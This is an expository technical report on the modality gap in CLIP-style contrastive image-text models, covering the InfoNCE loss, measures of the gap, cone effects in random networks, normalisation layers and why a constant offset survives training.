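# The modality gap in toy models of contrastive image-text learning

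## What the gap is and how small models are used to study it

The modality gap is a separation between image embeddings and text embeddings in models that place both in one shared space. An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network produces from an input. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million images with their captions. Training moves the embedding of each image toward that of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions. After training, however, the image embeddings lie in one region of the space and the caption embeddings in another.

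Researchers have attributed the modality gap to the way untrained networks bunch their outputs together, the loss function, the temperature setting inside the loss, pairs that training has not yet matched up, and captions that leave out most of what a picture shows. All of these act at once in a full-sized model, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Researchers use toy models because they can switch off one cause and leave the others unchanged.

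### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP is a dual encoder. One network encodes images, another encodes text, and the two share no weights. Both output vectors with the same number of coordinates, 512 by default. CLIP then rescales every vector to length one, so each embedding is a point on the unit sphere in 512 dimensions. The similarity of an image embedding $x$ and a caption embedding $y$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For vectors of length one, the cosine equals the dot product $x\cdot y$, and $\|x-y\|^2 = 2(1 - x\cdot y)$, so ranking by highest cosine gives the same order as ranking by smallest distance. To classify a photograph without further training, a user writes a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to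 the photograph.

Training works on batches of $N$ pairs. The loss, known as InfoNCE, treats each image as a multiple-choice question whose answers are the $N$ captions in the batch, and each caption as a question whose answers are the $N$ images:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_j\cdot y_i/\tau)}\right]$$

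Each fraction is a softmax, which turns a row or column of similarities into probabilities that add up to one. The temperature $\tau$ divides the similarities first. An invented batch of three pairs shows the arithmetic:

| | "a dog on grass" | "a red car" | "a bowl of fruit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Car photo | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Fruit photo | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

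At $\tau = 0.1$ the dog photo's row becomes 3, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the right caption gets a probability of 20.1/30.2, or 0.67, and the loss for that row is −log 0.67 = 0.41. The losses for the other two photos are 0.50 and 0.65. The losses for the captions, calculated down the columns, are 0.33, 0.69 and 0.50. The average of all six losses is 0.51, compared with log 3 = 1.10 for uniform guessing.

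With the same embeddings and $\tau$ lowered to 0.01, the dog photo's row becomes 30, 20 and 10, the correct caption gets nearly all the probability, and the loss of the whole batch falls to 0.0036. Most of that loss comes from the fruit photo, whose similarity to its own caption is only 0.04 higher than its similarity to "a red car". At a low temperature, the loss depends strongly on narrow margins and hardly at all on wide ones.

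CLIP learns $\tau$ together with its weights. It starts at 0.07 and ends at 0.01, as Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, recount. The algebra is often tidier with the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/\tau$, which therefore climbs from about 14 to 100. (Some papers print the multiplier itself as $\tau$, so their formulas look upside down next to this one.)

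### Measuring the gap

The usual measure starts from averages. The gap vector is the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding,

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i ,$$

and its length $\|g\|$ is the centroid distance. On a sphere of radius one it runs from 0 to 2. A second measure, linear separability, asks how well a flat boundary can tell the two kinds of embedding apart. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, fit a linear classifier on 80% of the embeddings and score it on the other 20%. An accuracy of 100% means that images and texts occupy disjoint regions, and 50% means that the classifier does no better than a coin.

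Centroid distance and separability can disagree badly. In one experiment, Fahim and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, fed both encoders the same 2,048 photographs, and lined up the two sets of embeddings before training. The centroid distance started at 0.00 and the separability at 50%. After 1,200 epochs (passes through the data), the loss had reached zero and the centroid distance was only 0.06, but separability was 100%. Their printed formula squares the distance, although the range they give, 0 to 2, is for the unsquared distance. If they did square it, the 0.06 corresponds to a distance of about 0.24. Either way, the gap looks small when measured by centroid distance, even though the classifier separated the two sets completely.

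Both measures can also miss a failure. Suppose four images sit at north, east, south and west on a circle, and each image's caption sits a quarter turn clockwise from it, so the north image's caption is at east. The images and captions then occupy the same four points. Their means coincide, so the centroid distance is zero, and no classifier can beat 50%, because every point holds one image and one caption. But each image is at a right angle to its own caption, with a cosine of 0, and has the same position as a wrong caption. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, use a rotation of this kind to argue that centroid distance compares distributions when it should compare pairs.

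*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports the average cosine between true partners alongside the centroid distance, because that average reaches 1 only when every pair coincides. Schrodi and colleagues add that the same centroid distance indicates a much larger gap when a model uses only a small patch of the sphere. Their Relative Modality Gap therefore divides the average distance between true partners by the sum of that average and the average distance between items of the same modality. Most of the literature still reports centroid distance, which is the measure used below unless another is named.

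### The discovery, and why it was odd

Liang, Zhang and colleagues named the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They ran 5,000 image–caption pairs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions, through CLIP and found a centroid distance of 0.82 at the learned temperature of 0.01. They found the same separation in models that pair text with video, medical images or amino-acid sequences. It also appeared in untrained models with random weights, which they attributed to the cone effect, the tendency of a deep network to map all its inputs to roughly the same direction.

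Expanding the square of $g$ gives the average image–image cosine, plus the average text–text cosine, minus twice the average image–text cosine. Half of 0.82² is 0.34, so two random items of the same kind have, on average, a cosine 0.34 higher than a random image and a random caption. That is a large difference for a quantity that ranges from −1 to 1, and it has nothing to do with what the images or captions are about.

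The loss does not reward this arrangement. If the embeddings could go anywhere, the loss would be lowest with each caption at the same point as its image. For example, if we merge each of the three photos in the table with its caption and space the merged points 120 degrees apart on a circle, true pairs have a cosine of 1 and false pairs a cosine of −0.5. At $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is then 0.0000006, compared with 0.51 for the embeddings in the table. Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* that, under ideal conditions, the optimum of the loss implies perfect alignment of images and texts, so the gap must come from the path that training takes or from conditions that are less than ideal.

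CLIP can still match images with captions despite the gap. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) describes the pattern as local alignment with global separation. A caption is nearer to its own image than to other images, while images as a group stay away from captions as a group. The table shows how this can happen, since at $\tau = 0.01$ the loss is already down to 0.0036 even though no photo has a cosine above 0.30 with its own caption.

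### Three kinds of toy model

The simplest toy model has no networks. It treats embeddings as free points on a sphere, and the experimenter either moves them by hand or lets the gradient of the loss move them. Liang and colleagues fixed six image points 15 degrees apart on the equator of a three-dimensional sphere, then moved the six caption points towards the equator and computed the loss at each position. In two of the pairs, each image was closer to the other pair's caption than to its own. A second run corrected this so that the two loss curves could be compared. In this kind of model, the experimenter knows the exact coordinates of every point and which pairs are mismatched, and can calculate the loss for any arrangement, including ones that training would never produce.

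Yaras and colleagues add a restriction that makes the model analytically tractable. They give every embedding one extra coordinate, equal to $+\gamma$ for images and $-\gamma$ for texts, and scale the remaining coordinates by $\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ to keep the length at one. The number $\gamma$ is the half-gap. This offset puts the centroids at least $2\gamma$ apart, and farther if the averages of the other coordinates also differ. If CLIP's centroid distance of 0.82 came entirely from this offset, $\gamma$ would be 0.41, and even a pair that agreed perfectly in every other coordinate would have a cosine of only $1 - 2\gamma^2 = 0.66$. The assumption of a constant offset is based on earlier measurements, in which the difference between modalities was perpendicular to the variation within each.

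Free points have no encoder, so each one can move independently. In a real network, two similar photographs get similar embeddings whether or not that lowers the loss, because the same weights produce both. Experiments with free points also tend to use few points and few dimensions. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) objects that most explanations of the gap rest on numerical examples with a small number of pairs. The number of dimensions may also matter. Fahim and colleagues cite earlier work in which the CLIP loss closed the gap for free points in three dimensions, whereas a gap opened in their own 512-dimensional encoders.

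The next kind of toy model includes encoders again, but they are small and train on simple data. Mager and colleagues use handwritten digits and no text. They make two distorted copies of each digit by rotating it, cropping it and adding noise, and feed one copy to each of two transformers with four layers and 48-dimensional outputs. The two networks start with identical weights and then train separately. "Modality" here means only which network produced the embedding. Both networks initially give the same image the same embedding, so a gap that appears later must have arisen during training, and differences between pictures and language cannot have caused it. They repeat the training at 14 fixed temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0.

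Schrodi and colleagues keep the text and control what it contains. Their synthetic dataset, MAD (Multi-modal Attributes and Digits), shows digits that vary in colour, size, thickness, swelling and fractures, with captions such as "5-large-yellow". The vocabulary has 28 entries, including the start and end markers. Every caption names the digit, and the experimenters vary the number of attributes listed with it from one to five without changing the images. They therefore know exactly how much of each image its caption leaves out, which nobody knows for photographs from the web.

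Small encoders resemble CLIP more closely than models that can be analyzed exactly. The data are known, but no one can write down the function a trained network computes, so the evidence comes from measurements over repeated runs. The MAD experiments used three random seeds at each of three learning rates and kept the best learning rate. A shuffled list of attribute words also lacks the grammar and ambiguity of a real caption.

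The last kind of toy model is not trained. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) construct the embeddings directly. They give every concept $i$ one direction for images, $\phi_i$, and one for text, $\psi_i$. For each image-text pair, they draw a random list $z$ of concept strengths, with zeros for absent concepts. The image embedding is then $x = \sum_i z_i\phi_i$ and the text embedding is $y = \sum_i z_i\psi_i$, each with a little noise. In their main setting, the space has 256 dimensions and there are 2,048 concepts, of which 1,024 occur in both modalities, 512 only in images and 512 only in text. Each concept is absent with probability 0.99, so a typical image contains about 15. For the shared concepts, they choose the angle between $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$. They generate 50,000 pairs to train the tools they are testing and 10,000 to evaluate them.

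The true concept directions in such data are known, so the experimenter can check the direction a method finds against the true one, which is impossible with CLIP. The model cannot explain where a gap comes from, because no encoder is trained with the contrastive loss. It also has no built-in constant offset of the kind that Yaras and colleagues study. Its modalities differ in their concept directions instead, so applying results from one of these models to the other requires an argument. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real embeddings may not be sums of independent concepts.

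### Concept directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

A concept direction is the vector along which an embedding moves when a given concept is present. If "green" has such a direction, then adding green to a scene shifts its embedding the same way whether the scene shows a car or a door. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store concepts as directions that add up. This is true by construction in sampled embeddings. In trained models, researchers have to estimate the directions. One way is to average the text embeddings of every green thing in a balanced set of captions and subtract the average of the whole set. The objects roughly cancel out, leaving the direction for green. Schrodi and colleagues apply the same method to images, which gives two estimates for each concept, one from text and one from images.

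A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on embeddings from a frozen encoder to test whether a property can be read from them. It computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and compares it with a threshold. Linear separability is the score of a probe for modality. Mager and colleagues train that probe alongside another for the digit class, where guessing would score 10%. A successful probe shows that the embeddings contain the information in a simple form, but not that anything else in the model uses it.

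Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it can find concepts the experimenter didn't think to look for. It approximates an embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The weight on each direction is called a latent. In the simplified form that Lee and colleagues analyse, the SAE computes $\tilde z = \sigma(W^\top x)$ and reconstructs the embedding as $\tilde x = W\tilde z$. The columns of $W$ are the learned directions, and $\sigma$ sets all but the largest few latents to zero. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\tilde x$. On their sampled data, the SAE shared by both modalities has 8,192 latents, of which up to 16 can be active at a time. Ideally, each latent represents one concept in both images and text, but an SAE may instead learn separate image and text latents for the same concept, which is called modality split.

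## Why two untrained encoders already place their outputs apart

The modality gap exists before training. Liang and colleagues measured a centroid distance of 1.19 in a CLIP model with random weights, compared with 0.82 in the trained model. They attribute the initial gap to the cone effect and to differences in the random weights, which lead the two networks to bunch their outputs around different directions.

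### How narrow the cones are

Liang and colleagues passed 5,000 items from MS COCO through each of three trained networks and computed the cosine between every pair of outputs from the same network. The average was 0.56 for ResNet-18 (a convolutional image classifier), 0.47 for CLIP's vision transformer and 0.51 for its text transformer. Even the least similar pairs had positive cosines, of 0.23, 0.05 and 0.01 respectively. Two independent random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

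With random weights the averages were higher still, and an untrained ResNet reached 0.99. The cone also remained when these untrained networks received noise as input (Gaussian pixels for the image networks and random integers for the text network). The cone therefore can't require training or real text. Earlier work on language models had attributed it to training on text in which a few words are very common.

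"Cone" is a slightly misleading word in high dimensions. If the average cosine is $c$, each embedding is approximately

$$x_i = \sqrt{c}\,a + \sqrt{1-c}\,e_i ,$$

where $a$ is a direction that all the embeddings share (the axis) and $e_i$ is the part specific to input $i$. The specific parts are perpendicular to the axis and nearly perpendicular to one another. At $c = 0.56$ the shared part has length 0.75 and the specific part 0.66, so the embeddings sit about 42 degrees from the axis and hardly any lie close to it. At $c = 0.99$ the angle is about 6 degrees.

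### One random layer by hand

The theory concerns the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that alternates linear layers with a simple nonlinear function called an activation. The activation here is ReLU, written $\phi$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Theorem 1 of Liang and colleagues takes two fixed input vectors $u$ and $v$ with $\|u\| = r\|v\|$, and a layer with $d_{\text{out}}$ units whose weights $W$ and biases $b$ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance $1/d_{\text{out}}$. If

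$$\cos(u,v) < \frac{2r}{1+r^2},$$

then, with probability at least $1 - O(1/d_{\text{out}})$,

$$\cos\big(\phi(Wu+b),\,\phi(Wv+b)\big) > \cos(u,v).$$

For inputs of equal length, the right-hand side of the condition is 1, so any two different directions satisfy it. If one input is twice as long as the other, their cosine must start below 0.8. The biases make this condition necessary. When the same random vector is added to two vectors that point the same way but differ in length, the shorter one turns further, which opens an angle between them.

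The theorem covers one pair of inputs at a time and gives only the direction of the change. For its size there is a standard formula, which Cho and Saul derived in 2009 and which Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, restate. In a very wide ReLU layer without biases, two inputs at an angle $\theta$ leave at an angle $\theta'$ with

$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

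Two perpendicular inputs ($\theta = \pi/2$) therefore leave with a cosine of $1/\pi$, or 0.32.

We can calculate the 0.32 directly. For perpendicular inputs of length one, each unit receives two independent Gaussian numbers, one from each input, which we can rescale to variance one because the scale doesn't affect the cosine. The ReLU of such a number has an average of $1/\sqrt{2\pi} = 0.40$ and a mean square of 0.5. The average product of the two outputs is 0.40², or 0.16, and dividing by 0.5 gives a cosine of 0.32. The outputs of perpendicular inputs are similar only because ReLU outputs have a positive average.

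Theorem 1 also includes random biases, which both inputs share. For unit inputs, the linear step turns the dot product $u\cdot v$ into $u\cdot v + 1$ on average, and each squared length into 2. Perpendicular inputs therefore have a cosine of 1/2, or an angle of 60 degrees, before the ReLU. The formula then gives a cosine of $(0.866 + 2.094 \times 0.5)/\pi = 0.61$ after it. The ReLU halves the average squared length back to 1, so the same calculation works for the next layer.

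| Layers | Cosine without biases | Cosine with the biases of Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

With biases, each layer more than halves the distance between the cosine and 1, since the shared bias replaces $c$ with $(1+c)/2$ and the ReLU raises it further. Without biases, the cosine approaches 1 more slowly and reaches only 0.87 after ten layers. Jakub and Nica show that the angle in networks without biases shrinks in proportion to one over the depth if the layers are infinitely wide. If the layers have finite width $n$, the angle shrinks by an additional factor of roughly $e^{-1/n}$ per layer. Over twelve layers of width 512, this reduces the angle by only about 2%, so the effect matters mainly when a network's depth is comparable to its width.

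Liang and colleagues tested how activations affect MLPs with 512 units per layer and standard normal inputs. With nonlinear activations, the average cosine rose quickly with depth, and with a sigmoid it reached 0.99 after two layers. The sigmoid maps every number to between 0 and 1, so its outputs here average 0.5 and vary little. A calculation like the one above gives about 0.85 after one sigmoid layer and 0.99 after two.

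Liang and colleagues found little cone effect in MLPs without activations and concluded that nonlinearity plays a crucial role. That conclusion is right for their set-up, but it depends on the length of the inputs. A standard normal vector in 512 dimensions has a length of about 22.6, so their bias vector, with a length of about 1, barely moves it. If the inputs had length 1, the shared biases alone would have raised the cosine between two perpendicular inputs to 0.50 after one linear layer and 0.67 after two. A cone can therefore come from the positive average of the activation, the biases, or both.

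### Different weights, different cones

Theorem 2 concerns a single output coordinate $h$ of a random network with weights and biases $\Theta$, applied to a random input $U$ of length one. The coordinate varies partly because the input varies and partly because the weights do. The theorem bounds the second share from below:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}[h_\Theta(U)\mid\Theta]\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[h_\Theta(U)]} \ge \kappa .$$

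Here $\kappa$ is approximately the average cosine between outputs of the previous layer. (Liang and colleagues write it as $\beta$, which this report uses for the inverse temperature.) In the right-hand column of the table, the cosine after four layers is 0.96, so at least 96% of the variance of a fifth-layer coordinate comes from the draw of the weights and at most 4% from the input. The input contributes little because all inputs give nearly the same fourth-layer output, so changing the input changes a fifth-layer coordinate much less than redrawing the weights can.

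Liang and colleagues tested this in real architectures by initialising a model 25 times, feeding every copy the same COCO data, and plotting the outputs in two dimensions with UMAP, which keeps near neighbours together. The outputs formed 25 separate clusters, one for each set of weights. UMAP can exaggerate the space between clusters, but a linear projection onto the directions of greatest variance also separated them. The result held for a ResNet, a vision transformer and a text transformer, and for noise inputs. Two encoders of the same design can therefore have a gap between their outputs for the same inputs if their initial weights differ.

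### Normalisation layers and skip connections

Real encoders also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. Batch norm subtracts each unit's average over the inputs in a batch. Layer norm subtracts, for each input, the average over all the units in the layer. Liang and colleagues found cones in networks with both kinds, even though a shared average produces the cone and either kind might be expected to remove it. They left the connection between normalisation and the cone to future work.

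Later theory shows that the answer depends on where the normalisation is placed. Straight after the first ReLU, in a network without biases, the shared part of the outputs is nearly the same positive number in every unit, so layer norm subtracts it. If two inputs have a cosine of 0.5, their outputs have a cosine of 0.61 after a plain ReLU layer, but 0.43 if layer norm follows the ReLU. *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings* (Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach, 2023) proves that in very wide networks of this kind, the representations of different inputs become closer to perpendicular with depth. The paper's bound on the remaining deviation shrinks by a factor of about 1.27 per ReLU layer. In its experiments, subtracting a fixed constant, the average output of the activation, worked as well as subtracting the mean that layer norm computes.

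If a linear layer comes between the ReLU and the normalisation, its random weights turn the shared positive number into a different shift for each unit, positive in some and negative in others. These shifts average out to about zero over the whole layer, so layer norm, which subtracts the layer's average, barely changes them. Batch norm removes them because it normalises each unit separately, but the next ReLU creates a new positive average.

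Research on untrained classifiers supports the same conclusion. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) proved that an untrained network can assign every input to the same class. A cone explains this because the boundary between two classes initially passes near the origin, so outputs that all lie well to one side of the origin fall on the same side of the boundary.

In *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025), Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues extended the analysis to normalisation in ReLU networks. Placing batch norm or layer norm after the ReLU gives roughly even predictions. Batch norm before the ReLU leaves a moderate bias that does not change with depth. With layer norm before the ReLU, the bias grows with depth, as it does without normalisation. The theory assumes random Gaussian inputs, but the distributions for CIFAR-10 photographs closely matched it. Handwritten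 digits from MNIST followed the same trends with larger deviations, because their pixels are similar from one image to the next.

CLIP's text transformer ends with an activation, then a linear layer, then layer norm. In this order, layer norm fails to remove the shared part, so the theory predicts a cone at the output. The ResNet's average cosine of 0.99 is harder to explain, because its batch norm should stop the cone from narrowing with depth. One possible reason is that batch norm subtracts stored averages in evaluation mode. These usually start at zero, so in an untrained network it would subtract nothing.

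A similar theorem about batch norm has a narrower scope. *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks* (Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach, 2021) proves that batch norm drives representations towards right angles, up to an error that shrinks as the layers get wider. The proof is for networks without activations and for a version of batch norm that rescales without subtracting the average. The paper also shows that random networks without batch norm align their inputs, but its plots use the absolute value of the cosine, which counts opposite directions as aligned. A long product of random matrices squeezes inputs onto a line through the origin, with some on either side. This alignment need not move the average away from zero, so it doesn't by itself produce a gap between centroids.

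Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, slow the narrowing. Suppose a block passes its input through a random linear layer, a ReLU and a second random linear layer, then adds the original input back. If the original input and the second layer's output have equal length, two perpendicular inputs produce outputs with a cosine of about 0.16, half the value without the skip. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, analyse the effect over many layers. In plain networks with a tanh activation, the cosine between two inputs converges exponentially to a limiting value. With skip connections the convergence is only polynomial, so a network of ordinary depth can stay well short of the limit. Their model has no batch norm or convolutions.

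Transformers combine skip connections and layer norm with attention, which mixes information between positions in a sequence. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested one untrained transformer block on random sequences of token vectors. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs, whether or not the inputs already shared a common component. This increase is much smaller than in a plain ReLU layer. They also measured hidden layers in trained models, where the average cosine varied a lot with architecture. It was at least 0.2 in every layer of the speech models, while most convolutional image models showed almost no cone.

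### From two cones to a gap

The width of a cone determines how far its centroid lies from the origin. For $n$ unit vectors with an average pairwise cosine of $c$, the squared length of the mean is

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i\Big\|^2 = \frac{1}{n} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)c \approx c ,$$

so the centroid has a length of about $\sqrt{c}$. If the images have an average cosine $c_x$, the texts $c_y$, and the axes of the two cones meet at an angle $\omega$, the centroid distance follows from the law of cosines:

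$$\|g\|^2 \approx c_x + c_y - 2\sqrt{c_x c_y}\,\cos\omega .$$

Two independent random axes in 512 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so $\|g\| \approx \sqrt{c_x + c_y}$. Two cones start 1.41 apart if each has an average cosine of 0.99, and 0.45 apart if each has an average cosine of 0.1. Liang and colleagues measured a gap of 1.19 in untrained CLIP, which is a half-gap of $\gamma = 0.59$. This would correspond to an average cosine of about 0.71 in each modality if both cones are equally wide and their axes are perpendicular.

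The axes would not be perpendicular if the embeddings came straight from a ReLU. All coordinates would be zero or positive, so both cones would lie in the same corner of the space. The outputs of two unrelated ReLU networks have an average cosine of about 0.32, by the same calculation that gave 0.32 for perpendicular inputs. With very narrow cones ($c = 0.99$), this would reduce the starting gap from 1.41 to 1.16.

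CLIP's final linear projections remove this overlap. Each encoder ends with a matrix that maps its features into the shared 512-dimensional space, and the two matrices start with independent random entries. A wide random Gaussian matrix roughly preserves the angles between the vectors it acts on, so it keeps a cone about the same width but sends its axis in a random direction. The two cones' axes therefore end up nearly perpendicular, even if the encoders underneath are exact copies that receive the same images. The projections must also match for the encoders to start without a gap. Mager and colleagues matched them in their experiment with handwritten digits by giving both networks identical weights throughout.

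Yaras and colleagues instead use the random projections to justify a model in which the starting embeddings, apart from the constant offset, are independent and spread uniformly over the sphere. Each embedding is uniformly distributed if one redraws the matrix many times. But in any one model all the images go through the same matrix, so if their features form a cone, their embeddings end up in the same random region and are not independent. The assumption is more reasonable if the constant coordinates first absorb whatever the embeddings in a modality have in common. A single offset coordinate with opposite signs for images and texts is still not quite enough for this, because two perpendicular cones also share a component along the sum of their axes, which has the same sign in both modalities.

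### From the starting gap to the trained gap

The cone effect explains a gap of about the right size at the start of training, without reference to the content of the images and captions. It doesn't explain why the gap is still there at the end. When Liang and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on COCO at a temperature of 0.01, the centroid distance increased from 1.19 to 1.30.

The same architecture can produce a much smaller starting gap. Before training a second model, Liang and colleagues rotated all its text embeddings with a single orthogonal matrix, chosen to bring them as close as possible to the matching image embeddings. This cut the starting distance to 0.04. The text encoder's final projection could absorb this rotation without any change to the rest of the network.

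In three dimensions, training closes the initial gap. Fahim and colleagues trained the standard CLIP model with only three output coordinates on 1,000 image–caption pairs from COCO. The two modalities started in separate cones, stretched into arcs, merged as rings and finally spread over the whole sphere. After 275 epochs the gap had closed. Separate cones at the start therefore don't guarantee a gap at the end. They aren't necessary for one either, since gaps also open in 512-dimensional models whose two encoders begin in the same place. If the modalities stay apart after the first step, the cause must be the loss and the path that training takes.

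## Why the contrastive loss tolerates a constant offset

The InfoNCE loss depends on how an image's cosine with its own caption compares with its cosines with the other captions in the batch. Moving all the captions away from all the images can lower all these cosines by the same amount, which barely changes the comparison. A gap that exists before training can therefore remain afterward while adding almost nothing to the loss.

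### How the offset cancels

In the constant-offset model of Yaras and colleagues, let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be all the coordinates of image $i$ and caption $i$ except the offset $\pm\gamma$, rescaled to length one. They hold whatever distinguishes one item from another, so we can call them the content. Then

$$x_i = \big(\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,u_i,\ \gamma\big), \qquad y_j = \big(\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v_j,\ -\gamma\big),$$

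$$x_i\cdot y_j = (1-\gamma^2)\,u_i\cdot v_j - \gamma^2 .$$

The softmax for image $i$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{\beta x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_i\cdot y_j}} = \frac{e^{-\beta\gamma^2}\,e^{\beta(1-\gamma^2)\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{e^{-\beta\gamma^2}\sum_j e^{\beta(1-\gamma^2)\,u_i\cdot v_j}} .$$

The factor $e^{-\beta\gamma^2}$ cancels, and it does so in the softmax for each caption too. What remains is the loss of the content alone, at a lower inverse temperature:

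$$\mathcal{L}_{\beta}(x,y) = \mathcal{L}_{\beta(1-\gamma^2)}(u,v).$$

So the offset affects the loss only by changing $\beta$ to $\beta(1-\gamma^2)$. The factor $1-\gamma^2$ appears because embeddings have length one, so a larger offset coordinate requires smaller content coordinates. If embeddings could have any length and the loss used squared distances, the offset would add $4\gamma^2$ to every squared image–text distance and cancel completely.

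For the trained CLIP that Liang and colleagues measured, $\gamma = 0.41$ and $\beta = 100$ give an effective $\beta$ of 83. For 100 pairs in which each caption has the same content as its image and the contents of different pairs are at right angles, the loss is $\log(1 + 99e^{-\beta(1-\gamma^2)})$.

| $\beta$ | $\beta(1-\gamma^2)$ | Loss without the gap | Loss with the gap | Slope at $\gamma = 0.41$ |
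|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.2 | 4 × 10⁻⁴² | 7 × 10⁻³⁵ | 6 × 10⁻³³ |
| 14.3 | 11.9 | 0.00006 | 0.0007 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 0.0045 | 0.024 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.67 | 2.98 | 1.56 |

At $\beta = 100$ the loss is practically zero with or without the gap. At $\beta = 10$ it is about five times as high with the gap, although still small. The last column gives the rate at which the loss rises with $\gamma$. It equals $2\gamma\beta p$, where $p$ is the total probability that the softmax gives to the wrong captions. Once $p$ is close to zero, closing the gap barely reduces the loss further.

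Real pairs seldom have such wide margins. Suppose the content of an image has a cosine only 0.05 higher with its own caption than with one rival caption. At $\beta = 100$, the gap raises the loss for that image from 0.007 to 0.016. Any remaining pressure to close the gap therefore comes mostly from pairs with narrow margins. A model with a trainable temperature can also remove this increase by raising $\beta$ by 20%.

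### Coordinates that do not vary

The identity requires an offset that is the same for every pair and perpendicular to the content. Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, tested how closely trained CLIP meets these conditions. They divided image–caption pairs from MS COCO into groups of 100 and computed a gap vector for each group. The vectors had an average length of 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the cosine between two groups' vectors averaged 0.99. The cosine between a gap vector and the difference between two images averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Random directions in 512 dimensions would give a standard deviation of 0.04, so the gap is nearly, though perhaps not exactly, perpendicular to the differences between images.

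Their explanation for this geometry begins with dimensional collapse, meaning that embeddings vary in only a few of the available directions. When they passed COCO images and captions through a CLIP model with random weights, 25 directions accounted for 99% of the variance in the image embeddings, and 230 did for the captions. Even if those two sets don't overlap, neither modality varies much in the remaining 257 of the 512 directions. In each of these, images have one nearly constant value and texts have another, because the two encoders start with different random weights.

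Their Lemma 1 then gives the gradient of the loss for an image embedding:

$$\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N\tau}\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,(y_j - y_i).$$

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the probability of caption $j$ given image $i$ plus the probability of image $i$ given caption $j$. The formula contains only differences between captions, so if all captions have the same value in some coordinate, the image's gradient in that coordinate is zero. The same holds with images and captions swapped.

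Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs of free points in 512 dimensions. Twenty-five coordinates varied only among images and 230 others only among texts. The remaining 257 were constant within each modality but differed between the two. The centroid distance started at 1.21 over all coordinates and 0.99 over the 257 constant ones. After 200,000 steps at $\tau = 0.07$, the 255 varying coordinates had aligned, while the constant ones still had no variance and the distance over them had fallen to 0.82. Zhang and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to the fixed length of the embeddings, because changing some coordinates forces the others to change. The final value equals the gap in trained CLIP, but this is probably a coincidence. The starting distance depends on the arbitrary choice to give the constant and varying coordinates the same scale.

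Lemma 1 assumes, without stating it, that the probabilities each caption receives from the images add up to one. Each image's probabilities over the captions do add up to one, but a caption's total across the images need not. In the batch of three photos from the first section, at $\tau = 0.1$, "a red car" receives 0.24 from the dog photo, 0.61 from the car photo and 0.35 from the fruit photo, a total of 1.20, while "a bowl of fruit" receives only 0.84. The proof of the lemma sets all these totals to one by applying Bayes' theorem, on the assumption that every image and caption occurs equally often. But the loss normalises the two softmaxes separately, so they need not be the two conditional distributions of a single joint distribution. When the totals differ from one, the gradient has an extra term that can move even a constant coordinate.

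### Attraction and repulsion along the gap

In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) study the case where the totals differ from one and conclude that collapsed dimensions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a lasting gap. Their loss replaces $x\cdot y/\tau$ with $-\|x-y\|^2/\tau$. On the unit sphere this is InfoNCE at half the stated temperature, so their $\tau = 1$ corresponds to $\beta = 2$.

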